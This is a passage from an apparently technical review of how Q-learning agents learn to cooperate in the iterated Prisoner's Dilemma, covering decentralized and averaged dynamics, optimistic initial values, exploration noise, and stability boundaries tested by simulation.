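Learners come close to making these jumps if they collect a lot of data and then use it all at once. In Meylahn's 2021 tests, the players kept their strategies fixed for a batch of rounds, exploring at ε = 0.1, and then updated their tables with a learning rate of 1. Against win-stay, lose-shift, the update produced the best reply in 56% of runs with batches of 1,000 rounds, and in 92% with batches of 16,000. Learners like these would very rarely learn to cooperate.

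### Letting one player switch first

The cycles disappear if the players do not always switch together, as in the algorithm Arslan and Yüksel (2015) proposed in *Decentralized Q-Learning*. Each player keeps its strategy for a long phase while it estimates its Q-values. If it finds a better strategy, it either switches at the end of the phase or, with some fixed probability, keeps the old one for another phase. They studied the algorithm's convergence in weakly acyclic games, where some sequence of best replies, by one player at a time, leads from any starting pair of strategies to an equilibrium.

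*Quantifying the likelihood of collusion by provably convergent reinforcement learning* (Meylahn, 2024), a conference talk, showed that the Prisoner's Dilemma with one round of memory is weakly acyclic. The journal article that followed, *Quantifying the likelihood of learning collusive strategy equilibria* (Meylahn, 2025), uses a smaller network of 16 points, one for each strategy, with an arrow from each strategy to its best reply. Meylahn uses this network to prove that the algorithm converges and to show how to calculate its likelihood of reaching each equilibrium.

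In the running example at δ = 0.9, if the players learn their best replies exactly and exploration is negligible, they reach the same equilibrium whenever both starting strategies lead to it. If the starting strategies lead to different equilibria, the first player to switch alone adopts the best reply to the other's strategy, which puts both players on the path that began with the other's strategy. Each player is equally likely to be the one who switches, so the chance of reaching each equilibrium from a random start is the share of the 16 strategies that lead to it: 13/16 for always-defect, 2/16 for win-stay, lose-shift and 1/16 for grim trigger.

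Breaking the simultaneity raises the chance of win-stay, lose-shift from 1.6% to 12.5%. Mutual defection remains the usual outcome, at 81%, because each switch still replaces the whole strategy.

### Learning in small steps

In Barfuss and Meylahn's averaged dynamics, published in 2023, the learners still have perfect information but use only part of it at a time. Each step calculates the average target for every entry in both tables from the two players' current strategies, including their exploration. Every entry then moves a fraction α of the way toward its target. The only random element is the starting table.

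They followed 250 random starting tables for each combination of α and ε, with δ = 0.99 and two sets of payoffs, one of which is the running example. At best, 40–50% of the starting tables led to win-stay, lose-shift, and only when α and ε were below about 0.1. At larger values, more than half led to always-defect.

The results also agree with the limits on grim trigger from the equilibrium calculations. At δ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, grim trigger narrowly fails to be an equilibrium in the running example, where δ must be below 0.986, and no starting table led to it. With the other payoffs, T = 1.25 and S = −0.25, the limit is 0.990, so grim trigger narrowly qualifies, and some starting tables did lead to it.

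Barfuss and Meylahn find it notable that the learners must leave some of their perfect information unused to cooperate this often. A small example shows how partial updates can help. Suppose both players start with always-cooperate and have identical value tables, with α = 0.1, δ = 0.9 and no exploration. The table below gives cooperation's lead in each state, which is the value gap with a positive sign where the player prefers to cooperate.

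| Updates made | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Resulting actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | C, C, C, C |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.59 | C, C, C, C |
| 4 | 0.48 | −0.04 | 0.22 | 0.48 | C, D, C, C |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.27 | −0.10 | 0.74 | C, C, D, C |
| 6 | 0.17 | −0.86 | −0.59 | 0.17 | C, D, D, C |

Against a player who always cooperates, defecting is worth 0.5 more in every state, so cooperation's lead shrinks in all four at first. With α = 1, a single update would set all four leads to −0.5, and both players would defect from then on. With α = 0.1, the lead after CD reaches zero first, and the players begin to retaliate against defectors. Defecting after mutual cooperation would now start a long run in which the players take turns exploiting each other. Its value drops from 10.5 to 6.95, while cooperating is still worth 10. Cooperation's lead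 after CC therefore grows again before either player stops cooperating in that state.

By the sixth update both players have reached win-stay, lose-shift, and they stay there. They nearly missed it, since the lead after CC fell to 0.17 on the way. The result also depends on the starting table. If all four leads had been equal at the start, they would have reached zero together and the players would have ended up at always-defect.

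The earlier *A theoretical analysis of temporal difference learning in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Masuda and Ohtsuki, 2009) showed that a learner with only two internal states learns to cooperate with players who retaliate, and to defect against those who always cooperate or always defect. In its simulations, two learners with four states could establish mutual cooperation if the learning rate was small enough. Barfuss and Meylahn later added a way to separate the effect of the learning rate from that of chance, and found that chance raises the share of cooperative runs well above 50%.

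### How an outdated estimate ends mutual defection

Under the averaged dynamics, learners that reach mutual always-defect stay there. While both players always defect, the target for defecting is 0.2 higher than the target for cooperating in every state. Every entry moves toward its target, so the entry for defecting stays higher than the entry for cooperating.

An ordinary Q-learner behaves differently because it updates only the entry it has just used. While it keeps defecting after mutual defection, its estimate for cooperating may be badly out of date, and it won't correct that estimate until it cooperates. It will cooperate if Q(DD, D) falls below the old value of Q(DD, C).

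Bertrand and colleagues prove that this can take two players all the way from always-defect to win-stay, lose-shift. The two players share one table and start in state DD with defection preferred in all four states, and δ is high enough for win-stay, lose-shift to be an equilibrium. For the case without exploration, the proof places these conditions on the initial values:

| Entry | Condition | Running example, δ = 0.9 |
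|---|---|---|
| Q(DD, C) | Above P/(1 − δ) | Above 0 |
| Q(DD, C) | Below R/(1 − δ) − (R − P)/(1 − δ²) | Below 4.74 |
| Q(CC, C) | Above R/(1 − δ) − (R − P)/(1 − δ²), and above Q(DD, D) | Above 4.74 and above Q(DD, D) |
| Q(CC, C) | Below R/(1 − δ) | Below 10 |

Bertrand and colleagues describe such starting values as "optimistic enough". Optimistic initial values, a standard device in reinforcement learning, are set higher than the correct values, so the estimate for an action falls when the learner tries it, and the learner switches to another. Here, the value set too high is that of cooperating after mutual defection, which is really worth −0.2 against a player who always defects. The starting value for continued cooperation is, if anything, too low, because permanent mutual cooperation is worth 10.

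We can work out the whole path for the running example with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. Let Q(DD, D) = 2, Q(DD, C) = 1.5, Q(CC, D) = 7 and Q(CC, C) = 6, and suppose the learners also prefer defection after CD and DC. These values meet all the conditions.

| Round | State | Both players | Entry that changes | Value after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–29 | DD | Defect | Q(DD, D) | Falls from 2 to 1.494 |
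| 30 | DD | Cooperate | Q(DD, C) | 2.08 |
| 31 | CC | Defect | Q(CC, D) | 6.49 |
| 32 | DD | Cooperate | Q(DD, C) | 2.56 |
| 33 | CC | Defect | Q(CC, D) | 6.07 |
| 34 | DD | Cooperate | Q(DD, C) | 2.95 |
| 35 | CC | Defect | Q(CC, D) | 5.73 |
| 36 | DD | Cooperate | Q(DD, C) | 3.29 |
| 37 | CC | Cooperate | Q(CC, C) | 6.04 |

**From always-defect to win-shift, lose-shift.** Each mutual defection gives a reward of 0 and leads back to DD, so the target is 0.9 times the current estimate, and Q(DD, D) shrinks by 1% per round. After 29 rounds it is 1.494, which is below the estimate for cooperating, still at its initial 1.5. Both players therefore cooperate in round 30, although nothing they have experienced suggests that cooperation is a good idea.

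**From win-shift, lose-shift to win-stay, lose-shift.** Because both players act from the same table, they cooperate in the same round and earn 1 each. They still prefer to defect after mutual cooperation, so they return to DD in the next round and the cycle repeats. Each cycle raises Q(DD, C) and lowers Q(CC, D). In the third cycle, Q(CC, D) drops to 5.73, below Q(CC, C), which has stayed at 6. The players now prefer to cooperate after mutual cooperation because, as in the earlier switch, experience has lowered the estimate for one action below the outdated estimate for the other.

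From round 36 the players cooperate in every round. Q(CC, C) rises toward 10, closing 1% of the remaining distance each round, while Q(CC, D) stays at 5.73 because neither player takes that action. Without exploration, the players never defect again.

Other starting values lead to different outcomes. If Q(DD, C) began at −0.1, Q(DD, D) would approach 0 and never fall below Q(DD, C), so the players would defect forever. If Q(CC, C) began at 3 instead of 6, Q(CC, D) would settle at 4.74 and never fall below Q(CC, C), so the players would alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection indefinitely.

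The learning rate α mainly affects how fast the players learn. Bertrand and colleagues show that the length of each phase is proportional to 1/α. With α = 0.01, the players in the example would defect 288 times before first cooperating.

A programmer can choose a table's initial values but may not know which ones to choose. Bertrand and colleagues suggest first training the learner in a game where both players act at random. In the running example, this gives values of 7.5 for defecting and 7.15 for cooperating in every state. These values violate the conditions, since Q(DD, C) is above 4.74 and Q(DD, D) is above Q(CC, C). Even so, after five mutual defections and five cycles, the players cooperate permanently, so the conditions are sufficient for cooperation but not necessary.

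### What the theorem guarantees with exploration

Exploration disrupts this path, because an accidental move can change an entry that the argument needs to stay fixed. Bertrand and colleagues' second theorem covers this case. It keeps the same starting conditions and requires ε to be small enough for win-stay, lose-shift to remain an equilibrium. Let η be the probability of failure that one is willing to accept. Then, if

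α ≤ C log(2/ε) / log(1/η),

where C is a constant, the players reach a cooperative strategy with probability at least 1 − η, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α.

In the theorem, "a cooperative strategy" means either win-stay, lose-shift or win-shift, lose-shift. The paper's summary of the result mentions only the first. The omission matters because a win-shift, lose-shift pair cooperates only half the time. The theorem also establishes only that the players reach one of these strategies, not that they remain there. The players keep exploring, and in the proof, accidental moves can send them from win-shift, lose-shift back to always-defect before they try again.

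The proof works by limiting the damage that accidents can do. A single update can change an entry by at most α(T − S)/(1 − δ). If few rounds contain an exploratory action, most entries stay close to their initial values, and the learners behave much as they would without exploration. The probability that at most k of the first N rounds contain such an action is at least

1 − 2ᴺεᵏ⁺¹.

This bound is very loose. In the worked example, one update could change an entry by 1.7, which is more than the original difference of 0.5 between Q(DD, D) and Q(DD, C). Guaranteeing the path would therefore require ruling out any exploration during the first 29 rounds. With k = 0 and N = 29, the bound is above zero only if ε is less than about two in a billion, whereas the exact probability of 29 rounds without exploration is 75% at ε = 0.01 and 5% at ε = 0.1. The theorem shows that the path survives some exploration,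 but it is little help in working out how much.

Bertrand and colleagues also simulated the shared-table learners, with payoffs equivalent to T = 1.125, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.125, and δ = 0.6. They ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each combination of α and ε, starting from optimistic values. Smaller α and ε made cooperation more likely, consistent with the theorem. No run cooperated at ε = 0.4, which they attribute to win-stay, lose-shift no longer being an equilibrium. But it is still an equilibrium at those settings, because the exact value gaps are all positive. The smallest gap is only 0.07, so a more likely explanation is that so much exploration disrupts cooperation when the gap is that small.

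### Separate tables can fall out of step

The shared table matters most in round 30, when both players cooperate for the first time. Two independent learners would also start cooperating in the same round if their tables began with identical values and neither explored, because they would encounter the same states, receive the same rewards and make the same updates. A small difference between their tables is enough to prevent them from switching together.

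Suppose player 2 starts with Q(DD, C) = 1.49 instead of 1.5, and everything else in the example stays the same. For both players, let the values after CD and DC be 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. After 29 mutual defections, both have Q(DD, D) = 1.494. That is below player 1's estimate for cooperating but just above player 2's, so in round 30 player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects.

Player 1 receives S = −0.2 and moves to state CD, where its best entry is 1. The target is −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7, so Q(DD, C) falls from 1.5 to 1.42 and player 1 prefers defection again. Player 2 receives 1.5 and raises its Q(DD, D) from 1.494 to 1.585. One more mutual defection would have led player 2 to cooperate too, but exploiting player 1 has made defection look better.

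Both players defect in round 31 and return to DD. Player 1's estimate for defecting then falls again until it is ready for another attempt:

| Round in which player 1 cooperates | Player 1's Q(DD, C) afterwards | Player 2's Q(DD, D) afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.42 | 1.585 |
| 38 | 1.35 | 1.587 |
| 45 | 1.29 | 1.605 |
| 51 | 1.24 | 1.639 |

Player 2 comes very close to cooperating in round 38, when its estimate for defecting has fallen to 1.492. After that, each attempt to cooperate lowers player 1's estimate for cooperating and leaves player 2 with a higher estimate for defecting.

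Whether player 1 gives up at once depends on Q(CD, D), its estimate for defecting after being exploited. If that value is above about 1.83, Q(DD, C) stays above 1.494 despite the loss, and player 1 cooperates again after the next mutual defection. But this persistence makes matters worse, because it rewards player 2 for defecting. If both players value defection after CD and DC at 4 instead of 1, player 2 exploits player 1 in every other round, 39 times in all, before player 1 returns to defecting after DD. By then player 2's Q(DD, D) has risen to about 4.8, and it would take well over 100 consecutive mutual defections to bring it below 1.49.

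Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that both proofs depend on self-play and that this is the main limitation of their analysis. They note that in Barfuss and Meylahn's simulations, separate learners keep switching between strategies but still cooperate most of the time. Explaining this would require analyzing how the learners divide their time among strategy pairs in the long run, which Bertrand and colleagues leave for future work.

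Meylahn and Schäfer have since proved a more limited result for separate tables with constant exploration. If α is small enough, the learners will repeatedly return to every pair in which each strategy is the best reply to some strategy. These pairs include mutual always-defect, so cooperation is never permanent. When δ is high enough, they also include mutual win-stay, lose-shift, so learners that fall out of step will eventually return to cooperation.

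The proof relies on exploration, which makes any finite sequence of actions possible. Eventually, player 2 will act for a long stretch as though it were following some fixed strategy, whatever its table contains. With a small α, player 1 can learn the best reply to that apparent strategy during the stretch, and player 2 can learn a best reply to player 1 in the same way.

A "small enough" α is again far below practical values. In the running example with δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, Meylahn and Schäfer's formula requires α to be less than one billionth, but their simulations mostly use values between 0.1 and 0.2. The theorem also does not establish what share of rounds the learners spend in each pair. Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that these shares settle at fixed values regardless of the starting tables, and they estimate those values by simulation.

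## Simulations with constant exploration: how chance fluctuations favour cooperation

Under the averaged dynamics, at most half of the starting tables led to win-stay, lose-shift, and learners that reached always-defect stayed there. Ordinary learners instead update after individual rounds, so their estimates drift with the other player's accidental moves, and a large enough drift can change which action a learner values more. Barfuss and Meylahn found in 2023 that these fluctuations roughly double the share of runs that end in cooperation.

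### A million rounds of ordinary learning

Their first experiment used the payoffs of the running example and updated one entry after every round, with α = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.98. They started 1,000 pairs of learners from random tables and tracked how often both players had cooperated in the previous 1,000 rounds. After about a million rounds, the learners were cooperating almost all the time.

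The correct values at these settings suggest how learners can leave mutual defection. If both players defect except by accident, defecting after DD is worth 0.33 and cooperating is worth 0.12. Defecting has a positive value only because the other player cooperates by accident once in 200 rounds, which gives the defector a payoff of 1.5. In a long stretch without such an accident, the learner's estimate for defecting falls slightly every round, while its estimate for cooperating hardly changes because it rarely cooperates. After about 440 rounds without an accident, the estimate for defecting is below the estimate for cooperating, and the learner begins to cooperate.

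The other player has about an 11% chance of going 440 rounds without an accident, so such stretches are common over a million rounds. In Bertrand and colleagues' proof, the path to cooperation also started with an outdated estimate, but that depended on suitable initial values, whereas here chance repeatedly creates the opportunity. Many attempts will fail because the other learner is still defecting, but there is time for many more.

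Cooperation is harder to dislodge than defection once both players follow win-stay, lose-shift. That strategy's smallest value gap at these settings is 0.46, compared with 0.20 for always-defect, so it takes a larger error to reverse a preference. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that this kind of difference in stability is crucial, but they did not model the fluctuations mathematically.

### Batches separate chance from the average

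To isolate the effect of chance, Barfuss and Meylahn built a learner whose randomness they could adjust. It plays a batch of K rounds without changing its strategy, averages the results for each entry, and moves the entry a fraction α of the way toward that average. With K = 1, this is ordinary learning. As K grows, the averages become more accurate. With an infinite batch, the learner follows the averaged dynamics exactly, so the difference between a finite and an infinite batch is due to chance.

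They again ran 1,000 random starts with the same payoffs. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Ordinary learning | Batch learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds per update | 1 | 2,048 or 4,096 |
| Learning rate α | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Exploration rate ε | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Discount factor δ | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Result | Both players cooperate in almost every round | Over 80% of runs are in the win-stay, lose-shift pair |
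| Rounds needed | About a million | About 100,000 |

The batch result is about twice the best share under the averaged dynamics. This comparison is conservative, because at α = 0.3 those dynamics mostly led to always-defect. Batching may not be why the batch learners were ten times as fast, because they also explored ten times as often and had three times the learning rate.

Even in a batch of 4,096 rounds, some entries receive so few observations that their estimates remain noisy. At ε = 0.1, two always-defect players reach state CC only about ten times per batch, and each cooperates there about once every two batches. If both happen to cooperate in that state, each earns 1 from an action whose average reward is −0.14. When this is the batch's only observation of that action, the update raises its estimate by 0.3 × 1.14 = 0.34. This exceeds defection's lead of 0.215, so both players now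 prefer to cooperate after mutual cooperation.

The lucky round involves both players, so they can switch together, which avoids a mismatch between their separate tables. Such a round occurs about once in 160,000 rounds, which is close to the time the batch learners took to cooperate. The players have now reached grim trigger, which is not an equilibrium at δ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, so they are likely to change strategy again. In Barfuss and Meylahn's runs, the shares of always-defect and grim trigger first rose and then fell, while the share of win-stay, lose-shift kept rising.

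This kind of luck affects the win-stay, lose-shift pair less. Its smallest gaps are in CC and DD, where the players spend about 90% of rounds. A batch contains about 170 trials of defection after CC and 18 after DD, so a single unusual round changes the average much less.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, later analysed these fluctuations mathematically. They showed that the size of the noise is proportional to 1/√K, so a batch four times as large halves it. They then calculated how often learners switch between cooperation and defection in a one-round stag hunt, where R > T > P > S and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equilibria. With both players acting from one table and little exploration, the rates depend on K approximately as follows:

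rate of leaving defection ≈ exp[ −K(P − S)² / (α(R − S)²) ]

rate of leaving cooperation ≈ exp[ −K(R − T)² / (α(T − P)²) ]

Each numerator contains a squared value gap, and each denominator contains the spread of payoffs that produces the noise. Larger batches therefore make both kinds of switch exponentially rarer. With R = 4, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the exponent for leaving cooperation is 64 times as large as the one for leaving defection, so learners escape from defection far more easily than from cooperation.

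These formulas don't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma with memory, which Geng and colleagues simulated instead. Their payoffs rescale to T = 1.25 and S = −0.25, the other set that Barfuss and Meylahn used. With batches of 64 rounds, pairs that initially preferred defection in every state moved to win-stay, lose-shift, although exploration in these runs fell from 1 to 0.01 instead of staying constant.

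### More cooperation, or faster cooperation

Barfuss and Meylahn repeated the batch experiment with both sets of payoffs, batches of 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, and a range of learning and exploration rates. For each combination, they recorded the share of 1,000 runs in the win-stay, lose-shift pair after two million rounds, and how long that share took to reach 40%. The final share was close to 100% for many combinations, but the settings that gave the most cooperation were not always the fastest to reach 40%.

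Too much exploration kept cooperation low. At ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.99, win-stay, lose-shift is still an equilibrium in the running example, but its smallest gap is only 0.03. The gap for always-defect is 0.245, so ordinary fluctuations are much more likely to end cooperation than defection.

The learners learned slowly when they explored too little. At ε = 0.03, the lucky round described above would occur about once in 20 million rounds, over 100 times less often than at ε = 0.1. The learners still came to cooperate at this exploration rate, so they must have other ways out of mutual defection, but those also depend on accidents. When accidents are rarer, cooperation is harder to reach but better protected once it exists.

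Larger learning rates sped up learning, but some also reduced the final share of cooperation. Batch size had no consistent effect across combinations. With α and ε at 0.1 or 0.2, batches of 3,000 to 5,000 rounds quickly produced high cooperation.

This trade-off may explain some of the disagreement with earlier work. Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that Sandholm and Crites, who found little cooperation between two Q-learners in the 1990s, ran their simulations for too few rounds and with too little exploration. The trade-off also matters in practice, because an algorithm that needs a million rounds to learn to cooperate may never do so if its designer replaces it, or its market changes, after 10,000.

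The best amount of exploration also depends on the game and the type of learner. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that an intermediate amount eliminated the defecting outcome. However, its learners adjusted their action probabilities directly and played a game in which defection damaged a shared environment.

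### How the learning rate and discount factor combine

Barfuss and Meylahn kept the discount factor close to 1. In *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023) varied both the discount factor and the learning rate. Their Q-learners played with T = 1.2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2, a weaker temptation than in the running example. For each setting, the researchers discarded the first four million rounds, then measured cooperation as the share of cooperative actions over six million rounds at ε = 0.01, averaged over 50 runs.

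They found three regions. Cooperation was high when α was low and δ was high, and it disappeared when α was high and δ was low. When both were low, it survived at a low level. They then studied four settings more closely:

| α | δ | Location | What the learners did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | High cooperation | Answered a defection with one round of mutual defection, then cooperated again |
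| 0.5 | 0.9 | Edge of high cooperation | Often kept cooperating after being exploited |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Full defection | Almost never restored cooperation |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Low cooperation | Mostly defected, with repeated returns to mutual cooperation |

The high-cooperation region extends to much larger learning rates than the averaged dynamics suggest. At δ = 0.9 it reaches α ≈ 0.5, whereas the averaged dynamics favoured cooperation only when α was below about 0.1. The weaker temptation probably explains part of the difference.

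Cooperation in the fourth setting is surprising because always-defect is the only equilibrium there. With these payoffs, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium only when δ is above 0.2, and grim trigger only when it is above 0.17. The learners switched between CC and DD more often than independent draws of the two states would produce, which is the pattern of win-shift, lose-shift. When two learners happen to cooperate in the same round, both earn 1 and raise their estimates for cooperating, so they can keep matching each other's actions for a while without being at an equilibrium.

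At the edge of the high-cooperation region, one player often cooperated in every round while the other alternated between cooperating and defecting. Ding and colleagues describe the first player's tolerance of these defections as a possible warning sign that cooperation is about to fail. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) still use the three regions to summarise the two-player case and also place unequal payoffs near the edges.

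Ding and colleagues derived two conditions for where tolerance begins. The first compares the exploited player's options. Tolerating exploitation in every other round is worth (1 − 0.2δ)/(1 − δ²), counted from a round in which both cooperate. Retaliating once and then returning to mutual cooperation is worth δ/(1 − δ). The two are equal at δ ≈ 0.57, and retaliation is worth more above that. (Their printed formula gives 0.48, apparently because of a sign error.)

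The second condition concerns the exploiter. Suppose the tolerant player defects by accident just as the exploiter defects. The exploiter then earns 0 instead of 1.2, and its estimate for defecting falls by an amount proportional to α. This one surprise is enough to make it prefer cooperation if

α > (T − 1)/(T − δ²),

with R = 1, P = 0 and S = 1 − T. At δ = 0.9 the limit is 0.51, close to the simulated edge. The match is good, but the reasoning does not fully explain it. A higher α makes the exploiter stop exploiting sooner, which should help cooperation, yet cooperation is lower beyond the edge. A high α also makes every other preference easier to overturn, and this instability may matter more.

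To measure the effect of exploration, Ding and colleagues switched it off after 200 million rounds and observed which cycle each of 2,000 runs settled into. At α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, exploration had increased cooperation when the temptation was weak and reduced it when the temptation was stronger. At the second and third settings in the table, it made little difference. These comparisons need some caution because the paper swaps the cooperation rates of two cycles. The correct rates are 50% for alternating between CC and DD, and 75% for alternating between CC and one-sided exploitation.

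### Why measure time instead of convergence?

As long as exploration continues, no strategy pair is permanent, so the share of runs in win-stay, lose-shift after two million rounds might change later. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore measure occupation time, the share of rounds spent in each pair or state.

They argue that this measure is also more useful for a regulator. Continued exploration can help pricing software in a changing market, and the harm to customers depends on both how high prices are and how long they stay high. Two sellers that alternate between long price wars and long periods of high prices never converge, but they may still overcharge customers most of the time.

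Occupation time is a meaningful property of the learners only if it eventually stops depending on how they started. Meylahn and Schäfer's theorem for separate tables guarantees only that the learners keep returning to certain strategy pairs. They could keep returning to both win-stay, lose-shift and always-defect while the proportion of time they spend in each keeps changing or differs between runs.

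The theorem also holds only for very small α. For payoffs rescaled to T = 1 and S = 0, the limit is

α < 2D²(1 − δ)² / [ D²(1 − δ)² + 4096δ² ],

where D is the smallest value gap that a learner could face against any of the 16 strategies, multiplied by 1 − δ. In the running example with δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the gap against always-defect is 0.215. Dividing by T − S = 1.7 to rescale it, and then multiplying by 0.1, gives 0.0126, so D can be no larger than that. The limit on α is then at most 0.00000000096, over 100 million times smaller than any value in Meylahn and Schäfer's main simulations. A learner that slow would need over 50 billion rounds to replace its initial estimates with ones accurate enough for the proof.

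The limit on α is looser for less patient learners, but still far too small to be practical. Even with the most favourable payoffs and discount factor in the main simulations, it is at most about 0.000017. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so learners with larger α may well behave the same way, but the evidence for that comes from simulations.

Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that occupation times settle at the same values from any start. A standard proof would require four conditions. They show that three hold but could not establish the fourth, which roughly requires chance to blur small differences between starting points. Random noise in the payoffs would probably help establish it, but the ordinary game has only four possible rewards and no such noise.

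They tested the conjecture by running each setting from ten different sets of initial Q-values. One set had every value equal to the highest payoff, and another had every value equal to the lowest. Three used the correct values for the three equilibria, and five were random. They treated a setting as settled if, after 200 million rounds, the occupation times of the main strategy pairs differed by less than five percentage points across all ten runs.

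Simulations passed this test more readily with more exploration and faster learning. With small α and ε, learners that started at different equilibria could still have different histories after 200 million rounds. High discount factors also caused difficulty, because they make Q-values fluctuate more and the learners can spend very long periods in one pair before switching. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore kept α and ε at 0.1 or above and δ at 0.85 or below in their main simulations. Barfuss and Meylahn's ordinary learners, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.98, are well outside this range, so their near-total cooperation after a million rounds may differ from their long-run average.

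### Predicting which equilibrium lasts longer

How long learners stay at an equilibrium depends on the size of the fluctuations and on how large a fluctuation is needed to leave. Meylahn and Schäfer predict the outcome using only the second factor. They reason that the exploration rate is the same everywhere, and that a strategy is most likely to change in the state with the smallest value gap. Win-stay, lose-shift should therefore last longer than always-defect if its smallest gap is the larger of the two, and should end sooner if it is the smaller.

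Without exploration, these gaps are R − T + δ(R − P) for win-stay, lose-shift and P − S for always-defect. The first is larger when

δ > (T + P − R − S)/(R − P).

The threshold is 0.7 in the running example. Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium above 0.5, but between 0.5 and 0.7 it is the more fragile of the two equilibria. Geng and colleagues' stag-hunt formulas lead to a similar comparison, in which cooperation lasts longer when R − T exceeds P − S. Repetition adds δ(R − P), the payoff lost in one round of punishment, to the R − T side.

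With exploration, the condition for Q-learners becomes

δ > 2(T + P − R − S) / { (1 − ε)[ 2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S) ] }.

In the running example it gives these thresholds:

| Exploration rate ε | Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium when δ is above | It should outlast always-defect when δ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
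| 0.15 | 0.70 | No value below 1 |

The stability threshold rises quickly with the exploration rate ε, and above ε ≈ 0.14 no discount factor is high enough to meet it. Cooperation therefore becomes the less stable outcome at exploration rates far below those at which it stops being an equilibrium. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) had also found that the existence of a cooperative equilibrium is not enough for cooperation to emerge, since cooperation required stricter conditions than a stability criterion from evolutionary game theory implied.

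The learning rate does not appear in the boundary because it changes the size of the fluctuations, which the derivation ignores. The derivation also assumes that learners spend all their time at the equilibria, which Meylahn and Schäfer acknowledge is not true. They call the boundary a heuristic, so its usefulness depends on how well it predicts the simulations.

### Testing the boundary

The main test covered 13,680 settings. These combined three learning rates and three exploration rates, each between 0.1 and 0.2, with four discount factors from 0.55 to 0.85 and 380 pairs of values for R and P. Meylahn and Schäfer ran each setting from ten starts, with 200 million rounds per run, for a total of about 27 trillion rounds.

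They asked whether the boundary correctly predicted which settings were mostly cooperative, and scored it with the macro F1 measure. This measure rewards predictions that are usually right and that also find most of the actual cases, and it gives equal weight to cooperation and defection. A perfect score is 1, and always predicting the same outcome scores at most 0.5. The result depended heavily on what they counted as cooperation:

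| A setting counts as cooperative if | Score |
|---|---|
| Mutual defection takes up less than half of all rounds | About 0.95 |
| Cooperative strategy pairs take up more than half of the time spent in the five main pairs | About 0.91 |
| Mutual cooperation takes up more than half of the share it would have under win-stay, lose-shift | 0.7–0.9 |
| Mutual cooperation takes up at least half of all rounds | 0.6–0.7 |

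In each of the five main pairs, both players follow the same strategy. Three of the pairs are the equilibria, and the other two are always-cooperate and win-shift, lose-shift. Together the five accounted for 77–90% of the time on average, depending on α and ε. Meylahn and Schäfer count three strategies as cooperative: always-cooperate; win-stay, lose-shift; and win-shift, lose-shift. Including the last is generous, because at ε = 0.1 a pair using it spends about 43% of rounds in mutual cooperation and 47.5% in mutual defection. The pair therefore meets the conditions in the first three rows of the table but not the one in the fourth.

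The measures also differ in how they treat asymmetric rounds, in which one player cooperates and the other defects. The measure based on mutual defection effectively counts these rounds as cooperative, while the one based on mutual cooperation does not. Asymmetric rounds were most common near the boundary and where it predicted cooperation. Meylahn and Schäfer defend counting them as cooperative because the two players shared the roles equally, and taking turns earned more on average than mutual defection.

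The strictest measure is hard to satisfy even for players who follow win-stay, lose-shift throughout. At ε = 0.2, accidents limit such a pair to mutual cooperation in 67% of rounds. Learners who cooperated with each other only while at this strategy pair would have to spend three-quarters of all rounds there to reach the required 50%. The third measure allows for accidents by lowering the requirement to 33% at ε = 0.2 and 41% at ε = 0.1.

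The boundary is therefore a good predictor of when learners stop defecting most of the time, which is how Meylahn and Schäfer interpret it. It is a much weaker predictor of when they cooperate with each other most of the time. Moving the boundary in either direction lowered its score on the measure based on strategy pairs, so it is close to the best boundary of its kind for that measure.

For payoffs close to the running example, the boundary predicts that defection dominates at every setting in the main simulations, because the required δ is at least 0.90 and the highest δ in those simulations was 0.85. On the simulations' payoff scale, with P = 0.125 and ε = 0.1, R would have to exceed 0.73 at δ = 0.85, or 0.82 at δ = 0.55, for cooperation to dominate, but R is about 0.71 in the running example. The high levels of cooperation that Barfuss and Meylahn found with these payoffs were at discount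 factors of 0.98 and 0.99, which the boundary predicts will favour cooperation if ε is 0.1 or less.

Their batch results at ε = 0.2 fit less well. In the running example, the smallest gap for their learners at δ = 0.99 would be 0.16 for win-stay, lose-shift and 0.23 for always-defect, which should favour defection. Yet they report high cooperation at this exploration rate with batches of 3,000 to 5,000 rounds, probably because a batch reduces noise unevenly. A cooperating pair gets many observations in the states where its gaps are smallest, while a defecting pair gets very few observations after mutual cooperation. Fluctuations then differ between the pairs even at the same exploration rate, so comparing gaps alone underestimates cooperation.

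The boundary also becomes less reliable when learning and exploration are slow. The score based on strategy pairs falls to 0.85 when α and ε are both 0.05, and to 0.82 when both are 0.025. At those settings, the starting tables often still influence the learners after 200 million rounds.

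## Simulations with fading exploration, and human players in the same games

Two learners that keep exploring can always change strategy. If exploration fades to zero, each eventually settles on a fixed strategy, which depends on what the two learned before exploration ended and is not necessarily a good one. A learner that no longer explores never retries an action it has abandoned, so a wrong estimate of that action's value can stay in its table permanently.

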